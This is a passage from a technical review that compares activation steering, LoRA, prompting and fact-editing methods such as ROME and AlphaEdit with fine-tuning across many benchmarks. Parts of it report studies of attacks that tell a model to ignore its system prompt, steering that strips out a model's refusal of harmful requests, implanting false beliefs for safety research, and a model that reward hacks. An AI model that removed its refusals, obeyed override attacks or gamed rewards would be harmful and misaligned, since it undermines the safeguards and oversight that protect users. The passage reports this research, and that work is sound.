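| Gemma 2, 2 billion, layer 10 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 0.798 | 0.698 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion, layer 20 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.793 | 0.731 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion, layer 20 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 0.631 | 1.075 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion, layer 22 | 1.219 | 1.230 | 0.950 | 1.486 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion, layer 24 | 1.228 | 1.269 | 0.982 | 1.547 |

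The Gemma 3 rows use fewer concepts and longer answers, so scores should only be compared within a row. On the smallest model, LoRA beat the vector, and both could beat prompting. On each of the three larger models (9, 12 and 27 billion parameters), the vector beat LoRA by a wide margin and scored about 83 per cent as high as prompting. But at a later layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, the vector scored only 58 per cent as high as prompting, so the result depends on finding a good layer.

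The win over LoRA deserves some caution. Each method used 72 pairs of answers for training, the LoRA had rank 4, and the researchers say a longer search for good settings might have improved it. The comparison did not include full fine-tuning. RePS also added little on the largest models, where a vector trained with the ordinary loss did nearly as well.

For suppressing a concept, a system prompt that told the model to avoid it worked better than the vector in normal use, scoring 1.258 to the vector's 1.031 on the 27-billion-parameter model. The researchers then tested 20 rules of the kind a developer might set, using attacks in which user messages told the model to ignore its system prompt. The system prompt's score fell to 0.275, or 0.135 if it came after the user's message, while the vector scored 0.734. Prompting scored higher on the nine-billion-parameter model, at 0.561. The researchers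 explain that a model that follows instructions better also follows the attacker's instructions better.

This is the clearest case in which steering beats prompting for a reason that should still apply to newer models. It doesn't show that steering beats training, because the researchers did not attack a model fine-tuned to follow the same rules. In another attack, which filled the prompt with examples of broken rules, the vector did no better than a system prompt placed after the user's message, though that placement sometimes led the model to reveal the system prompt.

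In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to reduce side effects. A steering vector usually acts on every token, including those the model is writing, and this can damage the text even when the developer sets its strength carefully. Their vector acts on only a few tokens of the prompt. The model stores what it computes from those tokens and uses it while writing, so the vector continues to influence the text without being applied again.

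They also let gradient descent choose the strength α together with the direction v. This is awkward because the two multiply each other. If one training step changes them by Δα and Δv, the vector αv changes by

Δα·v + α·Δv + Δα·Δv.

The larger α or v is, the more it magnifies changes in the other. Bao and colleagues derive that the two learning rates should scale as reciprocals as the model gets wider, so that neither α nor v dominates. For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, the learning rate for α would scale with √4,096 = 64 and the one for v with 1/64. With this training, vectors applied to a few prompt tokens outperformed vectors applied to the whole text on AxBench, and they made a better trade-off between general ability and resistance to attacks. The design resembles LoReFT, which also edits only the prompt's tokens and was the best intervention in the original AxBench table.

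### SAE features with better labels

A developer who steers with an SAE feature relies on its label, and an automated label may be wrong. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued that AxBench had underrated SAEs for this reason. They labelled features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, which users had tagged with topics such as "baseball", rather than asking a language model to describe each feature. They counted how often each feature fired in each post, then looked for a tag whose posts the feature identified accurately. They dropped rare tags and features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each.

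With features from the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, steering on several of the forums came close to the LoRA score from AxBench. When Jørgensen and Hansen instead took 100 random features with their published labels, the result was roughly as poor as the one in AxBench, so the improvement seems to come from choosing and labelling features better. Leaving out the filter for influence on the output made only a modest difference. Features they chose purely for detecting a topic were usually good at producing it.

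The comparison with LoRA is indirect, though. Instead of training a LoRA on their own topics, Jørgensen and Hansen compared their scores with a LoRA score that Wu and colleagues had measured on other concepts, and forum tags are simpler than many SAE labels. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on those concepts, and it still outscored features. But easier topics can't explain all of the features' improvement, because features nearly caught up with prompting on the grade for including the concept.

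The bigger problem for a developer is that this procedure starts from the features and keeps the topics they match best. It shows that an SAE contains some very good steering vectors, but not that it contains one for the behaviour the developer wants to control. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as "controlled damage" that makes the model less useful in production, and see more use for it in research.

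They also checked the language model that graded the answers. It sometimes gave a concept score of 0 to answers that plainly contained the concept. In a trial with Danish students, they found no clear sign that the grader favoured one method over another, but the trial was too small to rule this out.

Choosing features well also helped in *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a test of Goodfire's tools for steering Llama models. The automatic tool made answers less coherent and changed behaviour less than the author wanted. On the largest model, steering with features that a language model helped select did better on both counts. Plain prompting was about the best method overall. Adding automatic steering to a simple prompt changed behaviour the most, but it reduced coherence as much as automatic steering alone.

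### Letting the strength vary

Most vectors push equally hard on every token, whether or not it needs it. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, kept the direction fixed and learned how far to push. They trained a probe to recognise the wanted behaviour and took its direction d at each layer. They then computed

h′ = h + (c·h + c₀)d,

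where gradient descent sets the vector c and the number c₀. Suppose d = (1, 0), c = (0.5, −1) and c₀ = 0.5. A token with activation (4, 1) gets a strength of 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and moves to (5.5, 1). A token with activation (0, 1) gets −0.5 and moves slightly the other way.

A rank-one LoRA can do much the same, but it must also learn the direction. The experiment therefore tests whether starting from a direction read off the model helps when examples are scarce. Hsu and colleagues gave every method about ten example answers for each of 11 tasks, which included translation, step-by-step mathematics and writing code in C++. The prompts did not mention the task. The table omits the task of overcoming refusals because only the two steering methods managed it at all.

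| Model | Contextual steering | Rank-1 LoRA | Rank-1 ReFT | Steering at fixed strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 58.3% | 62.4% | 65.1% | 52.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 86.3% | 78.8% | 76.8% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83.5% | 82.9% | 73.7% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 88.4% | 77.9% | 84.9% | 75.1% |

Contextual steering performed best on the three larger models. A fixed strength was enough to make reviews more positive, but varying the strength raised the average score on school mathematics from 42 to 76 per cent. Varying it also allowed finer control. In one demonstration, the method made the text in one field of a structured answer positive and the text in another negative, which steering at a single fixed strength cannot do.

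Both reading the direction from the model's internals and learning the strength by gradient descent contributed substantially to this result. When the researchers used a random direction but still learned the strength, Qwen averaged 72.4 per cent over all 11 tasks, compared with 86.5 with the probe's direction. With the probe's direction but a fixed strength, it averaged 65.1. Across the four models, using the probe's direction instead of a random one raised the average by 12 to 22 points.

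For most tasks, the head start required training the probe on about 200 labelled prompts that LoRA and ReFT were not trained on, though a label takes much less work to produce than a full example answer. Each task also had only 50 test prompts. A developer who wanted C++ would normally just ask for it, but the experiment withheld that instruction, so it tests learning from a few examples more than it compares steering with ordinary prompting.

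Hsu and colleagues also tested the learned directions as detectors. Averaged over the Qwen model's layers, the probe's direction detected the relevant concept 96 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for LoRA's and 66 per cent for a random direction. The difference was much smaller at each method's best layer. A developer who steers with the probe's direction can also use it to monitor the behaviour, which LoRA's direction does less reliably.

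### SteerScope

By 2026 some steering methods scored higher than prompting on AxBench's measure. That measure covers only two kinds of side effect, so a method could score well while making the model worse at mathematics or easier to jailbreak. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a broader test called SteerScope, which compares 23 methods on 15 measures, using the same two Gemma 2 models and 500 concepts as AxBench.

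One of the measures is how clearly the answers express the concept. Eleven cover side effects:

- fluency;
- relevance to the instruction, and a stricter test of following instructions;
- language understanding, general knowledge and mathematics;
- susceptibility to jailbreaks, and refusal of harmless requests;
- two kinds of social bias, and truthfulness.

The last three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how much of it remains with less training data, and how much it depends on which examples the developer uses.

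For each side effect, Yang and colleagues subtracted the steered model's score from the original model's. They put the losses on a common scale and averaged all eleven with equal weight. If steering lowered a model's mathematics score by a tenth of the possible range and left the other ten scores unchanged, the average loss would be 0.1/11, or about 0.009. They then varied the strength of each method and plotted the average loss against how strongly the model expressed the concept, so the comparison did not depend on a single setting.

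On either model, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing greater side effects. The strongest method, A-PSR, learns a direction for every layer and a gate that varies the steering strength from token to token. On the larger model, it raised the grade for the concept by 1.30 out of a possible 2, with an average loss of 0.12. Vectors read off the model generally offered a worse tradeoff between concept strength and side effects than learned interventions. Some weak interventions improved scores they were not meant to affect, and reversing the steering direction removed the improvement or turned it into a decline. This suggests that concepts overlap inside the model and that side effects are not just general damage.

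This finding doesn't show that prompting is better at every strength, because steering could push the concept further than the prompts did. A developer who needs that extra strength might accept the losses. The average also counts all eleven side effects equally, which few developers would do. Someone building a children's storyteller, for example, might care a lot about refusals and little about mathematics.

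The LoRA results bear more directly on whether steering is competitive with training. Yang and colleagues give the following figures for the smaller model. All columns but the last show changes in grade on the 0-to-2 scale, measured on English prompts. The last column shows the average share of the overall improvement that remained in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Share kept in other languages |
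|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 79% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| RePS vector | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 57% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Like steering, LoRA expressed the concept a little more than prompting did, but its answers were less relevant. A-PSR expressed the concept even more and lost even more relevance, and it kept as much of its effect in other languages as LoRA did. Neither LoRA nor A-PSR is clearly better. The RePS vector did worse than LoRA in every column, which is consistent with its earlier results at layer 20 of this model. In other languages, most methods expressed the concept about as well as in English, but their answers were less relevant and often less fluent.

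### The comparison nobody has made

| Date | Test and model | Best steering result | LoRA | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Wu and colleagues: Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion | LoReFT, 0.741 of 2 | 0.615 | 0.894 |
| 2025 | Turner and Kurzeja: Gemini 1.5, second version | Trained vector, 92.6% | at least 95% | 95% |
| May 2025 | *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*: Gemma 3, 27 billion | RePS vector, 1.269 of 2 | 0.982 | 1.547 |
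| April 2026 | Hsu and colleagues: Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Contextual steering, 88.4% | 77.9% | Not in the main comparison |
| May 2026 | Jørgensen and Hansen: Gemma 2, 9 billion | Selected SAE features, close to AxBench's LoRA | Not measured on the same topics | Ahead of the features |
| October 2026 | Yang and colleagues: Gemma 2, 2 billion | A-PSR, concept +1.31, relevance −0.48 | +1.08, −0.30 | +0.96, −0.11 |

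The rows use different tasks and scales, so the scores can't show how fast steering has improved, but the methods can be ranked within each row. Steering did better than LoRA in three rows, worse in one and about the same in the other two. In every direct comparison of steering with prompting, prompting either scored higher or had fewer side effects.

The models in the table are small and getting old. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and the largest open model has 70 billion parameters. Only Gemini 1.5 was a leading laboratory's main product, and Google has replaced it several times since. Size alone doesn't seem to hurt steering relative to LoRA, since both RePS and contextual steering did worse than LoRA on the smallest model and better on the largest. But newer models also reason at length before they answer and use tools over many steps, which gives a small side effect more chances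 to accumulate.

Another limitation is that the tasks, such as making a model mention apple trees in every answer, are unlike what most developers want. They want a model to flatter users less or admit uncertainty more often, even in situations they didn't think to test.

A decisive test would use a current frontier model and a change of that kind, which its developer intends to release. One team would write the best prompt it could, others would use LoRA, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and another would use the best learned intervention. All would have the same data and tuning time. The researchers would adjust each method until side effects were equal, then compare behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, including long tasks with tools. Only a laboratory with access to such a model's weights could run the full test. None of the tests in the table comes close to this design, and most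 omit full fine-tuning.

### What steering costs

Zhengxuan Wu of Stanford NLP, lead author of both AxBench and the RePS paper, calculated that steering takes only slightly less computation than prompting. He objects that advocates call steering efficient without working out how much computation it saves. Even a 400-token instruction adds only 0.24 per cent to the computation for each new token in a context of 4,096 tokens. A developer who steers also has to store extra files and adapt the software that serves the model, so Wu advises trying a prompt first.

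Steering also saves little memory compared with LoRA, because a rank-8 LoRA at one layer uses only about 0.4 per cent of the memory that a 4,000-token context uses.

Preparing a vector often takes more computation. To find a good fixed strength, developers usually generate many answers at each candidate setting and grade them. This took Hsu and colleagues an average of about an hour per task on the Qwen model and nearly three hours on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Learning a variable strength took 168 seconds on Qwen and 218 on Llama, because gradient descent could work from the example answers without generating new ones. Bao and colleagues' joint training also avoids a separate search for each vector, though developers still have to tune the training settings once for each layer of a model.

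Data can matter more than computing time. Yang and colleagues measured how much of its full effect each method kept when given fewer examples. The difference of means kept a relatively large share with only a few, while LoRA and A-PSR needed more. But a large share of a small effect may be less useful than a small share of a large one. For example, a method that improved the score by 0.2 with all the data and kept 90 per cent of that would gain 0.18, while one that improved it by 0.8 and kept half would gain 0.4.

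HyperSteer also did well with few examples. It is a separate network that generates a steering vector from a description of the concept, so a developer can train it once and then use it for new concepts. But prompting also works from a description, and it needs no extra network.

### Whether steering survives further training

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, wrote steering into the weights of five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and then trained them further. They changed each matrix W that writes to the residual stream into

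W′ = W − a·d(dᵀW),

where d is a direction of length 1. This removes a fraction a of whatever the matrix would have written along d. With a plus sign, the same formula amplifies it.

The researchers removed the direction for refusal from one set of models and amplified the direction for brevity in another. They then either fine-tuned all the weights on general question answering or used reinforcement learning from human feedback. They didn't choose either set of training data to undo the steering, though about 0.1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples contained refusals.

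| Average over five models | Before steering | After steering | After further fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

The researchers measured durability as the share of the original effect that remained. Llama 3.1 8B refused 96 per cent of harmful requests before steering, 1 per cent after steering and 51 per cent after subsequent fine-tuning, so steering kept (96 − 51)/(96 − 1), or 47 per cent, of its effect. Averaged over the five models, steering against refusal lost 69 per cent of its effect in fine-tuning and 2 per cent in reinforcement learning. The two runs used different data, so the difference doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself weakens steering less. Steering for brevity kept its full effect after fine-tuning in the three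 Llama models, but lost most of it in one of the other two models and all of it in the other.

Further training restored on average only 0.4 per cent of what the researchers' edit had removed from the weights. Even so, some models began refusing again, through a different mechanism. A developer who checked the weights would conclude that the edit was intact, so the only reliable check is to retest the behaviour after each round of training.

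Refusal may be unusually hard to remove permanently, because the models had already learned it and a few examples could revive it. Glass and colleagues did not fine-tune the same behaviours into the models and then train those models further. Fine-tuning can also override behaviour from earlier training, so the losses don't by themselves show that steering is less durable than training. The losses may not matter to a developer who steers a model after its last round of training and serves it privately. They matter much more for a model with public weights, which users are likely to train again.

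## Editing single facts compared with further training

Steering changes how a model writes about many things at once, while model editing aims to change a single fact, such as making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This looks like a good task for control through internals, because a model might well keep a single fact in one place. The best-known editing methods, called locate-and-edit methods, use that idea by finding where the model recalls a fact and rewriting it there. They usually change the answer to the question they target. However, re-evaluations since 2025 have found that a well-run fine-tune changes more facts with less damage, and that models don't use edited facts the way they use real knowledge.

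### Finding a fact

Researchers write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". They use causal tracing to find the activations that carry the object, which takes three runs of the model. In the first run, they use the normal prompt and record the activations. In the second, they add random noise to the subject's tokens to hide the subject from the model. In the third, they add the same noise but copy some of the recorded activations back in. If the model then gives the right answer, those activations carried it.

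In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 on the normal prompt and 0.001 with noise. If restoring a few neighbouring layers raised the probability to 0.6, their tracing effect, as a fraction of the possible recovery, would be (0.6 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or 0.65.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) used this method to argue that the feed-forward parts of early and middle layers recall facts, mainly at the last token of the subject. It also introduced ROME, a method for rewriting a fact at that point.

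### Writing a new value

ROME treats a matrix W in the feed-forward part of a layer as a store of keys and values. The vector that enters the matrix is the key k, which represents the subject of a fact. The output Wk is the value, the information about that subject that the layer adds to the residual stream. To change the fact, the developer finds a value v that leads the model to the new answer, then changes W so that Wk equals v.

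The simplest change has no effect on any key at right angles to k. A matrix of the form ukᵀ has this property, because multiplying it by another key x gives u(k·x), which is zero if x is at right angles to k. Requiring (W + ukᵀ)k = v gives u = (v − Wk)/(kᵀk), so the edited matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ/(kᵀk).

This is a rank-one update because the added matrix is one column multiplied by one row. For example, if W is the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), then v − Wk = (−1, 1) and kᵀk = 1, so the rows of W′ are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

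| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), at right angles to it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1), a mixture of the two | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

The edit stores the new fact and leaves (0, 1) unchanged, but it also unintentionally changes the value for (1, 1). In general, the value for another key x changes by (v − Wk)(k·x)/(k·k), in proportion to its overlap with k. If the keys for the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre overlap, an edit that moves the tower to Rome will also move the museum part of the way there.

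### What ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit add

ROME finds v by gradient descent, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains: it searches for an output of the matrix that makes the model give the new answer. It also reduces interference by using statistics on the keys that occur in ordinary text. If C is the covariance matrix of those keys, the update that stores the new fact exactly and disturbs the existing keys least is

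W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀC⁻¹/(kᵀC⁻¹k).

The effect of C⁻¹ is to shift the change towards directions that ordinary keys seldom use.

MEMIT edits many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives its update for one layer as

Δ = (M − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹,

where the columns of K and M are the new keys and their target values. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out the main difference from ROME, which is that MEMIT no longer insists on storing each fact exactly. It accepts a compromise between the new facts and the old keys. In the toy example, if C were 0.25 times the identity matrix, the value for k would move only 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80 per cent, of the way to its target.

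*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT and reported that it could handle 100 times as many edits as other methods. One limitation the paper described is that teaching a model that Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple doesn't teach it that the CEO of Apple is Tim Cook. This makes sense if the subject supplies the key, because the second sentence has a different subject and needs its own edit.

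*AlphaEdit* (2024) projects the update onto the null space of the knowledge to be preserved, the directions in which a change does not affect the layer's outputs for the protected keys. In the toy example, a developer who wanted to protect (1, 1) could replace kᵀ with the row (1, −1), because its product with (1, 1) is zero and its product with k is still 1. The edited matrix then sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves (1, 1) unchanged. But it now sends (0, 1) to (1, 0), so the edit damages the unprotected key instead. Protecting both keys would make the edit impossible, because (1, 0) is (1, 1) minus (0, 1), and a linear layer that keeps its outputs for those two must also keep its output for (1, 0). A real layer has more room for edits because it has thousands of dimensions, but the same limit applies once the protected keys span the space.

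### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

The ROME paper reported that edits worked best, on average, in the places that causal tracing identified. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tracing 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and editing each one at several layers. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, success was slightly lower for facts with a stronger tracing effect there, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

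ROME succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time, on average, at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little under other measures of success and with other editing methods. Hase and colleagues then tried tasks that resembled tracing more closely, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2 per cent of the variation. They suggest this is because layers add information to the residual stream gradually, so a strong edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. Knowing where a model holds a fact may therefore not help a developer choose where to change it.

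Later work has mostly supported them. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited three models on five datasets with a variant of ROME. They found that one fixed layer per dataset did nearly as well as the best layer for each fact, except on WikiBio, a set of biographies. Even there, the fixed layer did much better than the one chosen by causal tracing.

| Share of WikiBio edits that took effect | GPT-2 XL | Gemma 3, 12 billion |
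|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 0.890 | 0.930 |
| Best single layer for the dataset | 0.826 | 0.854 |
| Layer chosen by causal tracing | 0.689 | 0.682 |

Datta and colleagues could find good layers to edit from gradients, with little computation and without making any edits, so measurements inside the model can help. Causal tracing seems too unstable for choosing layers. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. Results are better in some models that handle more than text. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), the layers and words with larger tracing effects also gave better edits. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), layers chosen by tracing scored 95.2 per cent on the edited facts, compared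 with 94.8 per cent for the last three layers, though the difference was about four points on a finer test of generalisation.

An experiment on truthfulness suggests why locating a behaviour can look more useful than it is. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used probes to find the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Vectors made by averaging activations worked much better at these heads than at random ones. But when gradient descent chose the intervention, random heads worked as well as the selected ones, and about as well as fine-tuning across the whole model. Of 24 heads tried one at a time, five matched that result, and none of the five had scored well with the probes. The choice of heads therefore mattered only when the intervention was poor. This counts against interventions computed from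 the model's activations more than against learned ones, which can apparently work at many different heads.

### Editing under realistic conditions

Editing methods long reported success rates close to 100 per cent, partly because the usual test was too easy. It gives the model the correct answer up to each token and checks whether the model would predict the next one. In actual use, the model has to write the whole answer itself, and one wrong token can lead to more. If a model gets each token of a three-token answer right 90 per cent of the time when the earlier tokens are correct, it will write the whole answer correctly only about 73 per cent of the time.

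*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the usual test with a realistic one. The researchers made each edit on a fresh copy of a seven-billion-parameter chat model. The table gives results on ZsRE and CounterFact, the two standard sets of facts to edit. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and MEND uses a second network to predict the change in weights.

| Method | ZsRE, usual test | ZsRE, realistic | CounterFact, usual test | CounterFact, realistic |
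|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 | 0.562 | 1.000 | 0.867 |
| MEND | 0.967 | 0.288 | 0.997 | 0.478 |
| ROME | 0.964 | 0.741 | 0.996 | 0.836 |
| MEMIT | 0.950 | 0.685 | 0.997 | 0.797 |

Every method did worse than its reputation suggested, but ROME was still competitive with this form of fine-tuning when making one edit at a time. It was well ahead on ZsRE and slightly behind on CounterFact.

Repeated edits cause the larger problem. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited facts in GPT-J one after another and found that ROME and MEMIT increasingly damaged neighbouring facts. MEMIT stored each new fact less reliably than ROME, as expected from its compromise, but forgot little more than a third as many of the earlier ones.

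*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation. A model's activations vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts the activations by c in a direction where their typical size is s, the relative disturbance is |c|/s. A shift of 0.05 is negligible where activations are typically around 10, but it is five times the normal signal where they are around 0.01. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions differ in scale by a factor of more than a million, and a single edit often exceeded the normal signal in many of the small ones. Later layers then receive activations unlike those in training.

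Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't show that those small directions matter, so the case depends more on their experiments. In these, methods that edited the weights consistently damaged the model's core abilities. A simple retrieval system, which looks up the new fact and puts it in the prompt, did better under every condition they tried. The geometry also applies to any change in the weights, including fine-tuning, so it is not by itself a reason to prefer training to editing.

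### Fine-tuning done properly

For years, papers on model editing used fine-tuning as a weak baseline. The ROME paper found that a fine-tuned GPT-J learned every new fact but gave wrong answers to nearly 90 per cent of questions about similar subjects. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, traced much of this weakness to an unusual training procedure. Editing studies trained the model on one fact until it had memorised it, then moved on to the next and never went back, whereas ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set several times in small batches.

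One experiment compared training on facts one at a time with training on all of them repeatedly, using 1,000 facts split into five groups. When trained on one fact at a time, the model retained 96 per cent of the last group but only 51 per cent of the first, because later facts had overwritten earlier ones. When the training went through all the facts repeatedly, the model retained at least 97 per cent of every group. This change alone raised the success rate of FT-M, a fine-tuning method, from 75 to 99.7 per cent on Llama 3 and from 41 to 100 per cent on Mistral. Using larger batches then protected the models' general abilities.

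The finished method, LocFT-BF, trains a small part of the model, usually one matrix in one layer. The results below come from judging text that the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 wrote by itself after 3,000 edits from ZsRE.

| Method | Edited facts correct | Correct when rephrased | General ability (57.3 before editing) | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7 | 9.9 |
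| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7 | 12.3 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0 | 0.3 |

AlphaEdit did much worse on the other two models, Mistral and Qwen. They got under 4 per cent of the facts right, and the edits severely damaged their general ability. Across three models and three datasets, LocFT-BF beat the best rival by an average of 34 percentage points on the edited facts. It also stored 100,000 facts in a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. The model got 99.8 per cent of them right, but only 57.6 per cent when the questions were rephrased, and its general ability score fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

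LocFT-BF is weakest on rephrased questions. On CounterFact, which puts irrelevant text before the question, it got 11.8 per cent right on Qwen, compared with 40.9 per cent for MEMIT. MEMIT and AlphaEdit already train for this kind of noise, and LocFT-BF overtook them on the dataset when it did the same. LocFT-BF also needs all the facts available at once, because it goes through them repeatedly. Yang and colleagues suggest that a developer who receives facts one by one can keep the old ones and retrain on the growing set, which is practical because each fact takes a fraction of a second.

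Control through internals deserves some credit for this result, because confining the change to a small part of the model helped. Training all the weights, or several layers at once, did so badly that the researchers dropped it from the study. Interpretability research suggested looking at feed-forward matrices, but the researchers chose the exact location by ordinary tuning. They tried 160 candidates in Llama, and nearly all of them could store the facts. The choice mattered mainly because edits in early layers carried over best to new wording, while edits in later layers best preserved general ability.

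Locate-and-edit methods have improved since, but slowly. *FisherEdit* (October 2026) beats AlphaEdit on CounterFact by an average of 1.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the model. Gains of that size wouldn't close a gap like the one in the table.

### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

A model can repeat a new fact without drawing any conclusions from it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this in *Believe It or Not*. They wanted to know whether developers could give a model false beliefs for safety research, for example to see how it behaves when it is mistaken about its situation.

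They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. The claims ranged from plausible news events to subtle technical errors and outright absurdities, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Each came with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. The researchers compared three methods:

- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and the researchers used the most effective one.
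- **AlphaEdit.** They broke the description into single-sentence facts and edited each into the weights.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning.** A language model wrote 40,000 varied documents that took the claim for granted, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers trained a LoRA on these, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

One of the claims was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. The researchers tested whether the belief spread by asking the model to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules in commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested whether it held up under challenge by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asking it to criticise a text containing the claim, and having another model argue against the claim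 over four turns. They also used probes to check whether the model represented the claim the way it represents true statements.

| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the claim in related tasks and estimates | Mostly | Seldom | Mostly |
| Keeps to it under scrutiny and in debate | Often gives it up | Fails | Mostly, except for absurd claims |
| Looks true to an ordinary truth probe | Mostly | Much less often | Mostly, except for absurd claims |
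| Looks true to a probe trained to catch implanted claims | No | No | Only for the most plausible claims |

The probe in the last row came from a separate experiment on a smaller model that held 20 false and 20 true implanted facts. It missed all the false claims about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about events shortly before that. It detected the other false claims, but this doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them, since the documents may have left some other trace, such as an unusual number of words expressing surprise.

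Several other results suggest that training did more than teach the model to pretend. Making a trained reasoning model think for longer did not consistently weaken its belief, and it reversed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. Training worked for all but the absurd claims even when every document began with a warning that it was false. It stopped working when the researchers trained the model on conversations that instructed it to pretend the claim was true. Variety in the documents mattered, because when trained on paraphrases of the description, the model learned to state the claim but was much worse at using it elsewhere.

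The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which is designed to replace one short object with another. Slocum and colleagues report that if they left out the context, the model couldn't connect the separate facts into one story. If they included it, the key at the end of the subject also represented the surrounding words, so the edit attached the new value to a mixture of the subject and its context. Making more edits per claim did not consistently help. The results therefore provide little evidence about how AlphaEdit would handle a simple edit, such as changing a country's capital, but most beliefs worth changing have consequences, and AlphaEdit's edits did not extend to them.

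Synthetic documents are also far more expensive per fact. The model usually came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. The full set of 40,000 took about 20 million tokens, which cost about $80 per claim to generate with one Claude model or $16 with a small GPT model. Training also made the model bring up the claim in unrelated conversations, though mixing in web pages and marking the documents with a special prefix greatly reduced this.

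In November 2026, Sutradhar and Roger described a way to avoid training separately for each new fact in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a special tag, so that it would treat any new fact in the tag as its own knowledge. A response counted as a success if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag. On simple questions about facts it had not trained on, the success rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after 100 training facts and 0.86 after 10,000. These new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the model gave up a tagged fact more easily when users pushed back than it did a fact trained in separately. However, it kept most of its ability to tell real things from fictional ones, while training on a single false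 fact had damaged that ability.

Even training on documents may change a model less deeply than these tests imply. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used it to try to stop a model that learns to reward hack from becoming misaligned more generally. The model came to describe its own reward hacking as more aligned, but its misbehaviour spread further than before. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's answers to closely related questions but not what it did in other tasks. Developers who want to change how a model behaves probably have to train it on something closer to the behaviour itself.

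### The niche that remains

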